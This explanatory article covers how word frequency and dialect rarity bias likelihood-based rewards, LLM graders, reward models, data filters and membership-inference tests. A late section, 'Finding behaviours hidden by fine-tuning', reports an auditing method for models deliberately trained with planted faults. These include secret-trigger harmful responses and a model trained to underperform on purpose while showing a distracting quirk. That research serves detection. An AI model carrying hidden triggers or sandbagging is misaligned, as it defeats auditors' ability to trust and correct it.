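Word rarity still affects rewards that use plain probability instead of log probability. Suppose good reasoning doubles the probability of the reference answer. If the answer uses a common word, its probability might rise from 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 0.2. If it uses a synonym that is 100 times less probable, the rise is from 0.002 to 0.004, a gain of 0.002. The log probability rises by 0.69 in both cases. With a plain-probability reward, the model therefore learns much less from questions whose answers use rare words, unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each question.

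*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also raises a concern about synonyms. It compares two three-token answers with probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). Multiplying the probabilities and taking the cube root gives 0.18 and 0.32, so a small difference in one token's probability nearly doubles the score. The plain averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Averaging limits how much one low-probability word can lower the score, whether the word is merely rare or changes the answer's meaning. If the reasoning makes the model expect "ratified" where the reference answer has "not ratified", the low probability of "not" barely lowers the average of a long sentence.

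RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, to remove the influence of the question and the answer's wording. This score is the same for every attempt at a question, so in an algorithm that compares only those attempts, subtracting it matters only when the result is negative and RLPR replaces it with zero. RLPR then discards questions whose attempts all earn similar rewards, because they are probably too easy or too hard. A question could also be discarded because its answer uses rare words that stay improbable however good the reasoning is.

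These methods can work well. Yu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 49.4 for VeriFree and 52.0 for a method that uses a separately trained model to check answers.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards on short mathematics answers and long proofs. The table gives their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

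| Result after training | Reward for correct answers | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct when always picking the likeliest token | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Mathematics: correct when sampling | 41.4% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Mathematics: perplexity of reference answers | 13.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Proofs: perplexity of reference answers | – | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| Proofs: length of reasoning, in tokens | – | 470 | 9 |

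The probability reward left perplexity on proofs unchanged at 3.62. At that perplexity, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so the reward is practically zero whatever the model does. The log-probability reward lowered perplexity, but only to the level that ordinary fine-tuning on the reference proofs reaches, and the model almost stopped reasoning.

On mathematics, the log-probability reward produced models that kept some probability on every plausible answer. When the probability of a correct answer falls from 1% to almost zero, a plain probability reward barely changes, but a log-probability reward drops sharply. The log-probability reward should therefore help keep rare wordings available, though it also made sampled answers less accurate.

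Neither the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues nor the synonym example in RLPR tests whether training favours common phrasing. Such a bias could still arise through the model's reasoning. If the reference answers are in standard English, reasoning in standard English may raise their probability more than equally good reasoning in a dialect would, and so earn more reward.

The risk is more direct when the reward is the likelihood of the response itself, as in Yoon and colleagues' method. Two responses to the same prompt contain different words, so their frequency terms don't cancel, and a response containing "samovar" scores lower than an equally good one containing "kettle". They cap the reward, but this doesn't remove the difference.

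### Graders that favour familiar text

Developers also use language models to grade answers, both to evaluate other models and to produce rewards. The grading instructions mention qualities such as accuracy and clarity, not likelihood. But *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that model graders gave higher ratings to summaries with lower perplexity.

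Some preference for high-likelihood text is reasonable, because garbled summaries have high perplexity and deserve low grades. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore defines likelihood bias as overrating high-likelihood text and underrating low-likelihood text relative to human grades. Graders based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B both had this bias. Showing them examples of their most biased grades reduced it and in many cases also made their grades more accurate.

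A bias toward high-likelihood text could make a model favour its own writing when it acts as a grader. A model's outputs usually have high likelihood under that model, so it would tend to prefer them even if it couldn't recognise them as its own. It would also prefer similarly likely text by other authors, so testing it on such text could help distinguish this bias from self-recognition. These studies measured likelihood, not how often anything occurred in the training data, so any link to frequency is an inference.

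Using human grades as the standard also hides any bias that people share with the models. Zhang and colleagues argue that people do share it. They call the tendency to prefer conventional text typicality bias, and cite psychological evidence that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

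where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the answer with the higher likelihood per token also had the higher rating for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one large base model and 0.65 using another.

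If we read α as a Bradley–Terry weight, an answer whose average log-likelihood is one nat per token higher than its rival's would win about 64% to 66% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no bias. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

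π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so answers that were already common become more likely at the expense of equally useful rare ones. The size of the effect depends on answer length, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 71-token answer, an α of 0.57 per nat of the average equals 0.008 per nat of the total. With a β of 0.1, γ is 1.08, and the dialect answer in the earlier example would need 4.3 extra units of usefulness instead of 4.

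For a one-token answer, γ would be 6.7, so an answer twice as probable as another under the reference policy would become about 100 times as probable. This extrapolates from much longer answers, but it fits one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which models asked to name a US state kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. Asking for several states with a probability for each gave a much wider spread. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the resulting distribution closely matched how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public training corpus.

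In that experiment the researchers did measure frequency, though RedPajama is only a stand-in for the model's own training data. Their remedy restores the frequencies in the corpus, so answers that were rare there stay rare. Training on preferences also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human text they should match.

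### Word frequency in reward models

A reward model usually starts as a language model and could keep some of that model's preferences for common words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested this by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then compared the scores with the words' frequencies in written and spoken English.

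| Question asks for the | Models giving common words significantly higher scores | After controlling for positive or negative meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words tend to be common in English, which explains much of the effect for "best". It can't explain the effect for "worst", where the reward models gave higher scores to negative words. Rarity didn't always prevent a high score, either. One model ranked "sonder", coined in 2012, among its best answers. The study took word frequencies from a general word list and did not change how often any word appeared in training.

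Christian and colleagues suggested that the preference comes from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, provides evidence that preferences can carry over in this way. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma using identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". The log probabilities of the two pretrained models differed in the same way.

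The gap between the reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on about 100,000 comparisons reduced it substantially, but a large gap remained in other developers' reward models, which were trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons. The researchers controlled the choice of base model, so they have good evidence that it affects rewards. They did not measure or change how often "freedom" and "love" occurred in the pretraining data, so something other than word frequency may have caused the original difference.

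Weakening the penalty for leaving the reference policy would not be enough to remove a base model's preferences, because the reward model may have inherited them too.

### Dialect tests of reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to convert the prompts and answers from White Mainstream English into African American Language. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on the converted texts. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

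Some of the errors concerned safety. When a user asked in mainstream English for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored the refusal higher. When the request and answers were in African American Language, it gave the higher score to the answer that supplied a PIN. The penalty for diverging from the reference policy would not correct such an error.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two dialects. They report Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Positive values in the table mean a preference for mainstream English.

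| Comparison | Range of d | Models significantly favouring mainstream English | Models significantly favouring African American Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers converted by the program | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 |
| Answers to a prompt in African American Language | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 |
| Texts by people, without a prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 |

The results are very different for the 2,365 texts written by people, mostly tweets. The program may have produced unnatural sentences that deserved lower scores. But the tweets are unlike a chatbot's answers, and they were scored without a prompt, which is not how developers use reward models. An experiment with dialect speakers writing answers to real prompts would help decide between these explanations.

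Mire and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how much African American Language the preference datasets contain. They found it under-represented and suggested that this partly explains the drop in accuracy, but they did not test this by training reward models on data with more of it. Scarcity in preference data is also a separate problem from scarcity in pretraining text, and fixing one would not fix the other.

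Yang ran a different test on ten reward models, changing the dialect of each reasoning problem but keeping the answer the same. Answers to the standard versions scored higher for algorithm problems, by 0.43 on average, and lower for logic problems (by 0.08) and planning problems (by 0.14). Mathematics problems showed no clear difference. All the effects were small, with a d of at most 0.25 in either direction, and every reward model's preference changed with the task.

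Yang also scored isolated tokens as answers to a version of the "greatest thing ever" question. Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence against a penalty for rare dialects, because none of these words is a sensible answer to the question, and "wanna" may well be more common than "regardless". Yang measured neither the tokens' frequencies nor the dialect's share of the training data. The result mainly shows that scores for single words don't predict scores for whole texts.

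### Comparing two dialects side by side

A reward model scores each answer separately, but a language model acting as a grader often sees two answers at once and picks the better one. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference affects dialect bias. They asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, on 12 traits such as intelligence, politeness and incoherence.

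When the models rated each tweet on its own, the standard versions scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The effect size (d) for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. Most of the gaps grew when the models rated both versions together, with DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rising by about 52% on average. Naming the dialects in the prompt further widened the side-by-side gaps for two of the models, but the increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama.

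As in the matched grammar tests, pairing makes the one remaining difference stand out, and here that difference is mainly dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues asked for trait ratings rather than quality grades, and they neither measured nor manipulated the dialect's frequency. Stereotypes in the training data could produce the same ratings even if the dialect were common there. They also trained one Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for some traits and widened it for others, and the improvements were less reliable when the model saw both tweets together. A developer who tests a grader on one answer at a time could therefore underestimate the grader's dialect bias in pairwise comparisons.

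## Subtracting word frequency or a second model's score

A developer who finds that a score depends on vocabulary or dialect can try to correct the score itself. Most corrections subtract an estimate of how common the text is:

corrected score = log p(x) − log b(x)

Here p is the scoring model and b is the background, which is either a table of word frequencies or a second language model. The likelihood ratio for bacterial DNA had this form, but Binoculars divides instead of subtracting.

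The background must share the unwanted frequency effect for subtraction to remove it, but it must not contain the intended signal, or subtraction will remove that too.

### Word frequency

Linguists often correct for word frequency with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, when they use a model to predict how acceptable a sentence sounds to people. For a text of n tokens,

SLOR(x) = [log p(x) − Σ log p(xᵢ)] / n

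where p(xᵢ) is the word frequency of token i. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) explains the reasoning with two equally fluent sentences, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. The sentence about Tuvalu would probably have a lower likelihood, but only because fewer people write about Tuvalu.

Each token's log probability is its log word frequency plus its PMI with the context, so subtracting the frequencies leaves

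SLOR(x) = (1/n) Σ PMI(xᵢ, earlier tokens)

Hu and colleagues point out this equivalence and believe they are the first to establish it. They also describe the undivided score as comparing the hypothesis that the language model generated a sentence with the hypothesis that its words were drawn at random according to their frequencies.

The correction gives the kettle and samovar sentences the same score. Suppose "the" and the full stop each make up 5% of the training data, "is" makes up 1%, "kettle" and "boiling" each occur once in 100,000 tokens, and "samovar" occurs once in 10 million. The log frequencies then add up to −33.6 for the kettle sentence and −38.2 for the samovar sentence. Subtracting these from the log-likelihoods of −12.2 and −16.8, then dividing by the five tokens in each sentence, gives both a SLOR of 4.28.

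The second condition fails, though, when rarity is part of the evidence, as it did with misspelled spam. Suppose "fr33" is 1,000 times rarer than "free" and the rest of the sentence raises the probability of both spellings by the same factor. The misspelling then lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 nats but doesn't change the SLOR.

SLOR also fails the first condition for much dialect text. The words in "she be working" are all common, so subtracting their frequencies would leave nearly all the penalty for the dialect's grammar.

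### Learning how much to subtract

*Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) notes that earlier researchers had found SLOR to be the best predictor of acceptability, but SLOR did not perform well with the models it tested. This may be because SLOR subtracts the same amount for every model, however well the model uses context.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, proposed a version called MORCELA that learns the amount from human ratings:

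MORCELA = (log p(x) − β · u + γ) / n

Here u is the sum of the log word frequencies, β sets how much of it to subtract, and γ adjusts for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR. β and γ come from fitting a linear regression that predicts the ratings from log p(x)/n, u/n and 1/n.

Tjuatja and colleagues used 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal, which native English speakers in the United States had rated from 1 to 7. The sentences came in pairs, one acceptable and one not. The researchers scored them with models from two open families, Pythia and OPT, and tested each fit on sentences not used in that fit.

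For every model, MORCELA's scores correlated better with the ratings than SLOR's did, by up to 0.17. MORCELA's correlation reached 0.66 for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. The average ratings of two random groups of people correlated at about 0.86, which served as the ceiling.

| Model | Best β | Best γ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.892 | 8.2 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.756 | 11.0 |
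| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.645 | 11.6 |
| OPT, 125 million | 0.743 | 13.4 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 0.611 | 14.2 |

Every β was below 1, so SLOR subtracts too much, and it overcorrects more for larger models. For example, suppose "samovar" has already appeared several times in an article about samovars, and "kettle" in an article about kettles, and a model gives each word a probability of 0.5 when it comes up again. Their log probabilities are equal, so there is no frequency penalty left to remove. SLOR's numerator is still 4.6 nats higher for "samovar", because it subtracts a frequency that no longer affects the model's prediction.

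Tjuatja and colleagues tested this explanation on about 100 million tokens of held-out text. They measured how steeply each Pythia model's log probabilities fell as tokens became rarer. Models that predicted rare tokens better generally needed a smaller β. This agrees with Momen and Zarrieß's finding that surprisal follows word rarity less closely in larger models.

Most of the improvement over SLOR came from the length adjustment. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, fitting β alone reduced the squared prediction error by 1%, fitting γ alone reduced it by 20%, and fitting both reduced it by 26%. Dividing by length had made short sentences look worse than people judged them to be. A γ of 11.6 adds 1.16 to the score of a ten-token sentence and 0.58 to that of a twenty-token sentence.

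The value of β also depends on the raters. If they dislike rare words themselves, the regression will give a smaller β, even if the model penalizes rarity just as much. A developer therefore can't take 0.645 from this study and use it in a prompt filter. They would need to refit β on prompts labelled as harmless or as attacks, including harmless ones in the dialects and specialist vocabularies that the filter will process.

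### Counting words in a closed corpus

Pythia's training data is public, so Tjuatja and colleagues could count its tokens. OPT's is not, so they had the largest OPT model they tested generate a large number of short texts and averaged its token probabilities over them, much as Hopton and colleagues did with mGPT. (The main text reports 100,000 samples and the appendix a million.)

This assumes that a model generates words about as often as they occur in its training data. An easier option is to count words in another corpus. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of sentences that sound acceptable but make no sense, used word counts from English Wikipedia to calculate SLOR for GPT-2 and OPT.

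Any mismatch in word frequency between the two corpora biases the score. If "finna" is 100 times rarer in Wikipedia than in a model's training data, each occurrence makes SLOR's numerator 4.6 nats too high. A text with many such words could then score higher than equally fluent standard English, so the correction would favor the dialect instead of penalizing it.

Researchers who alter a model's training data also have to recount word frequencies in the altered data. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) trained models on edited versions of a corpus to see how they learned a rare construction. It counted word frequencies separately for each version, using the same tokenizer as the model. Otherwise, two models' scores could have differed just because the edits made some words more or less common.

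### Choosing training data with two models

A second language model can correct for common phrases and grammar as well as common words. Moore and Lewis (2010) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. They wanted to find sentences in a large general collection that were similar to a much smaller sample of text from their target domain.

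The obvious approach is to train a model on the domain text and keep the general sentences with the lowest perplexity. But this favours sentences that would be predictable anywhere. Moore and Lewis therefore trained a second model on a random sample of the general collection and scored each sentence s by

H_domain(s) − H_general(s)

where H is the negative log-likelihood per word. They kept the sentences with the lowest scores. Suppose "It was a good day" costs 4.0 nats per word under a model of parliamentary speeches and 3.8 under a general model, while "The rapporteur tabled an amendment" costs 5.0 and 7.5. The first sentence has the lower perplexity under the parliamentary model, but the second has the lower difference, −2.5 against 0.2.

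They justify the method with Bayes' rule. Suppose that some part of the general collection has the same distribution as the domain text. The probability that s belongs to that part is

P(domain | s) = P(s | domain) · P(domain) / P(s | general)

P(domain) is the same for every sentence, so ranking by this probability is the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio. The formula uses whole-sentence probabilities, but in practice the scores need to be divided by sentence length. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided log ratio had a correlation of −0.92 with length, so it would have selected mostly very short sentences. Selecting by it was not significantly better than choosing at random. After dividing, the correlation was only 0.04.

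In their main experiment, Moore and Lewis used 48 million tokens of European Parliament proceedings as the domain text and the 3.4-billion-token Gigaword collection as the general text. For each method, they trained a new model on the selected sentences and measured its perplexity on later proceedings.

| Selection method | Share of Gigaword kept | Perplexity on parliamentary text |
|---|---|---|
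| None | 100% | 135 |
| Perplexity under the parliamentary model | 36% | 124 |
| Effect on a word-frequency model of removing the text | 21% | 111 |
| Difference between two models | under 7% | 101 |

The difference method produced the best model from the least data. The third row shows an older method that checks whether removing a sentence from Gigaword would make Gigaword's word frequencies match the parliamentary text less closely. Like the word frequencies in Seo and colleagues' filter, it beat perplexity without using context.

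Researchers soon extended the method. *Exploiting Out-of-Domain Data Sources for Dialectal Arabic Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) describes a 2011 version for translation data that uses both languages and a 2013 version that uses neural networks. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) uses a pretrained transformer to select examples for classifying text under a new set of regulations.

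*Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (Axelrod, 2017) identifies several weaknesses in this method. If the two collections have the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the sentences can't be ranked. The selected sentences may also fail to cover the domain, since the method scores each one separately and could choose many near-copies of the same phrase. The scores also don't show how many sentences to keep. Axelrod's alternative builds the selection step by step. *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection* (2019) compares it with another successor to the original method, which groups words into clusters before computing the difference.

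A quality filter could use the same subtraction. CCNet scores web pages with a model trained on Wikipedia, and a filter could subtract from that score the score of a model trained on the web crawl. This would reduce the penalty for technical terms that are rare in both Wikipedia and the crawl, but it could leave a large penalty for dialect. Suppose a standard page has a loss of 4.5 nats per token under the Wikipedia model and 4.2 under the web model, while a dialect page has losses of 5.5 and 4.5. Subtracting gives 0.3 for the standard page and 1.0 for the dialect page. Because the web model has learned some of the dialect, the gap between the pages shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.7. This is the correct result if the aim is to collect text like Wikipedia, but as a measure of quality the score still penalizes dialect.

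### Testing whether a text was in the training data

To settle questions of copyright, privacy or fair testing, people want to know whether a model trained on a particular text. Training on a text raises the likelihood the model assigns to it, so the simplest test flags texts with high likelihood. Texts made of common words also have high likelihood, even if the model never trained on them.

To illustrate the problem, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare two texts in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*. One is an unseen text containing common words such as "boys" and "great", and the other is a training text containing the rarer words "erudite" and "conundrum". The popular Min-K% test, which averages the log probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, gives −0.88 for the unseen text and −2.94 for the training text, so it wrongly identifies the unseen text as the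 training text.

Their own test weights each token's probability by its rarity:

α = −p(token | context) · log p(token)

It limits α to a chosen maximum and averages it over the first occurrence of each distinct token. A token gets a high α if it is rare but the model predicted it confidently. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, α before the limit is 2.3 if the token makes up 1% of text and 6.9 if it occurs once in a million tokens.

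With the recommended maximum of 0.01, however, much of that contrast disappears. Assuming natural logarithms, the common token reaches the maximum at a probability of 0.22% and the rare one at 0.07%. The score then depends mostly on how many tokens reach the maximum, which requires only a very low probability.

Zhang and colleagues took word frequencies from large public web collections. The table gives AUROCs for telling training texts from others.

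| Texts and model | Perplexity | Min-K% | Adjusted for word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, GPT-3 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.725 |
| Chinese patents, Baichuan 13B | 0.608 | 0.643 | 0.699 |
| Chinese patents, Qwen1.5 14B | 0.599 | 0.637 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 13B | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.697 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.707 | 0.756 | 0.766 |

The adjustment usually helped. A rough frequency table was enough in a test on Wikipedia text, where building the table from 10 gigabytes of legal text instead of the same amount of web text lowered the AUROC only from 0.698 to 0.688.

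But these benchmarks count older texts as training data and newer ones as unseen, so a test can succeed by detecting changes in subject or style. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of new Wikipedia articles as training data. The same thresholds wrongly flagged between 7.5% and 10.3% of unseen texts from the same period as the training data.

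Duan and colleagues evaluated five tests for whether a model had trained on a text, comparing training texts with held-out texts from the same collection. In most domains, the tests did little better than guessing. The best overall subtracted a second model's loss on the text from the first model's loss. The researchers explain that the second model should have trained on the same kind of text but largely different documents, which is hard to arrange because developers collect many of the same web pages.

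Invented figures show why both requirements matter. Suppose a model gives unseen standard texts an average log-likelihood of −3.0 per token. Dialect lowers this by 0.5, and training on a text raises it by 0.2. Each row below shows the score after subtracting the log-likelihood from a different background model. Every background model gives standard texts −3.1.

| Background model | Unseen standard text | Unseen dialect text | Dialect text from the training data |
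|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Same dialect penalty, has not seen the texts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No dialect penalty | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Twice the dialect penalty | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Same dialect penalty, has also trained on the last text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, only the first of these background models gives the right result for all three texts. If a background model handles the dialect better than the scoring model does, the test misses the training text, and if it handles the dialect worse, unseen dialect texts look like training data. The last background model correctly removes the dialect penalty but also removes the evidence of training.

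The last failure probably occurred in Duan and colleagues' experiments. They tried eight second models, including SILO, whose training data included Hacker News posts from the same collection as the target's. On Hacker News, the AUROC for the largest target model was 0.518 with no second model, 0.565 with the best one and 0.453 with SILO. SILO may have learned some of these posts better than the target did, in which case subtracting its score would have made them look unseen.

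Other texts can also serve as the background. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) proposes replacing a few words in a text and subtracting the average loss of the altered versions under the same model. These versions share most of the text's wording, subject and dialect. However, in Duan and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia with the largest model, this method had an AUROC of 0.520, compared with 0.579 for subtracting the score of their chosen second model.

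Adding more background models brings diminishing returns. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models on random subsets of a web corpus, so that some models had seen any given text and others had not. Against a model of 140 million parameters, going from one background model to eight raised the AUROC by 13%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. The AUROC stayed below 0.7 for every model they trained in the usual way, with a single pass over the data.

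### What a nearly perfect background model leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to building an ideal background model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, using its developers' data in the same order. The only planned change was replacing 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they tossed a coin to decide which one to insert. The developers' original model, which had trained on none of these insertions, served as the background.

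The table gives AUROCs for documents that were new to the model and inserted once.

| Background model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.519 |
| OLMo 2 before the last stage of training | 0.603 |
| Same training data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Same training data in the same order, without the insertions | 0.767 |

The earlier version of OLMo 2 met the second condition because it hadn't been trained on the inserted documents. But it also hadn't been trained on the last stage's mixture of sources, so it didn't share all of the scoring model's frequency effects.

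Even the best background model did not share them perfectly. Research papers from arXiv, a public archive, accounted for 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. The retrained model was therefore trained on slightly more arXiv text than the original, and it assigned higher likelihoods to arXiv papers that neither model was trained on. Those likelihoods rose by an average of 0.042 nats per token, while including a paper in the training data added only another 0.023.

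This gain is direct evidence that a source's share of the training data affects the likelihood of unseen texts from that source. The earlier dialect comparisons gave only indirect evidence, because nobody had changed the dialect's share. Here, arXiv's share of the last training stage rose by about 0.12 percentage points. The gain is 172 nats over 4,096 tokens, far more than a change in the source prior could produce, so most of it must come from a smaller estimation gap.

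The gains from the smaller sources weren't proportional to the amount of added text, so Banaei and colleagues don't claim that relationship. They also can't rule out an effect from small differences in how the hardware ran the training. But two of the developers' own runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average on unseen text, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the arXiv result.

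They also measured the effect of repeating exact passages. One copy of an arXiv paper raised its likelihood by 0.023 nats per token, eight copies by 0.16, and 32 copies by 0.73, so the increase was roughly linear in the number of copies.

The leftover source effect can invalidate a test. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers would not help, because the source effect biases all their scores in the same direction.

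Comparing each document with an unseen one from the same source helps. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of the matched pairs. At a 1% false positive rate, setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share of inserted documents detected from 3.8% to 16.5%. The improvement was uneven, with 52% of Stack Exchange posts detected but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

### Finding behaviours hidden by fine-tuning

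A background model does not need to be nearly as precise when the signal is large. Perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, helps auditors learn what fine-tuning has taught a model. The auditor gives the fine-tuned model thousands of three-token openings from ordinary text and lets it continue each one for up to 100 tokens. A second model scores the continuations, and the auditor reads those that are much more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the second.

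Ranking text by likelihood alone would put boilerplate at the top of the list. Suppose a copyright notice has a loss of 0.3 nats per token under both models, while a false claim learned in fine-tuning has a loss of 0.8 under the fine-tuned model and 3.5 under the other. The notice is more probable, but only the false claim's loss differs between the models, by 2.7 nats per token.

Researchers tested the method on 76 models that others had trained to have a known fault, such as a false belief or a harmful response to a secret trigger. For most of these models, the top continuations revealed the fault. On AuditBench, a benchmark for detecting hidden behaviours, an AI agent given the top continuations had an average detection rate of 0.73, higher than with any other tool tested.

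The model before fine-tuning worked best as the background, but unrelated models from other families did nearly as well. Although they don't share all of the fine-tuned model's frequency effects, any general language model gives a copyright notice high probability and is unlikely to have learned the same planted fault. A mismatch of 0.1 nats per token would hardly affect a difference of 2.7, but it would obscure the difference of about 0.02 between training texts and unseen ones.

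The method can still pick out the wrong behavior, because the difference reflects everything that fine-tuning changed. One model had been trained to underperform on purpose and, as a distraction, to use double negatives. The method revealed the double negatives but not the underperformance. A fault that appears only in response to a trigger may also never show up in continuations of ordinary text.

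### Different tokenizers

Subtracting an unrelated model's average score per token can also mislead, because the two models may divide the text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the scoring model uses 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, and the background model uses 125 tokens with an average loss of 1.8 nats. The scoring model looks worse by 0.2 nats per token, but its total loss is 200 nats, compared with 225 for the background model, so it gave the text a higher probability.

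The solution is to add up each model's log-likelihood for the whole text, then divide both totals by the same count of words, characters or bytes. If the text in this example takes up 500 bytes, the scores are 0.40 and 0.45 nats per byte, and the comparison is correct. *Keep Calm and Switch On!* (2019) applies the same idea to SLOR, measuring length in characters.

Taylor and McCoy convert perplexities to a common token count instead. If model A divides a text into n_A tokens and model B into n_B, then

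adjusted perplexity of B = (perplexity of B)^(n_B / n_A)

They compared models from several families on a standard Wikipedia test, using Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, and the adjustment raised one Mixtral model's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99. The adjustment also changed some rankings. Qwen 2.5 3B had a lower raw perplexity than Llama 4 Scout (8.42 vs. 8.84) but a higher adjusted perplexity (9.09 vs. 8.81).

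These conversions work well for comparing two models on the same text, because the word or byte count is the same for both. Comparing different texts is harder. In the most common encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so a score per byte can make Chinese look more predictable than English. Scoring per word requires deciding where words end, which Chinese writing does not mark.

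Changing the unit also leaves the total unchanged. Scoring "buildin'" per word or per character stops its extra tokens from hiding its lower probability, but the developer still has to work out how much of the difference comes from how rare the spelling is in the training data.

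## Testing a score for source effects: a worked example

A developer can measure how much a score depends on a text's source before deciding whether to correct it. The first four steps of the audit require only the existing model and some labelled texts, while the fifth requires changing the training data.

This example uses invented data to show what each step can detect. Suppose a quality filter scores 10,000 web pages by negative log-likelihood per token, so a higher score is worse. A common source, such as standard English, supplies 9,000 pages, and a rare source, such as a dialect, supplies 1,000. Readers judge 20% of the pages in each source to be bad. Within each group, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. The filter deletes every page that scores above 3.4.

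| Group | Pages | Mean score | Share the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common source, good | 7,200 | 3.0 | 84% |
| Common source, bad | 1,800 | 3.6 | 31% |
| Rare source, good | 800 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Rare source, bad | 200 | 4.3 | 1% |

The rare source makes up 10% of the pages before filtering and 2.7% afterwards, although its pages are just as good.

### Labelling sources and scoring matched pairs

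The audit starts with a source label and a quality label for each text. A web address can identify the website a text came from, but identifying its dialect usually takes a classifier or a reader who knows the dialect. Classifier confidence is a poor guide to which labels to trust. Deas and colleagues had native speakers check texts that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. The speakers found features of it in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9.

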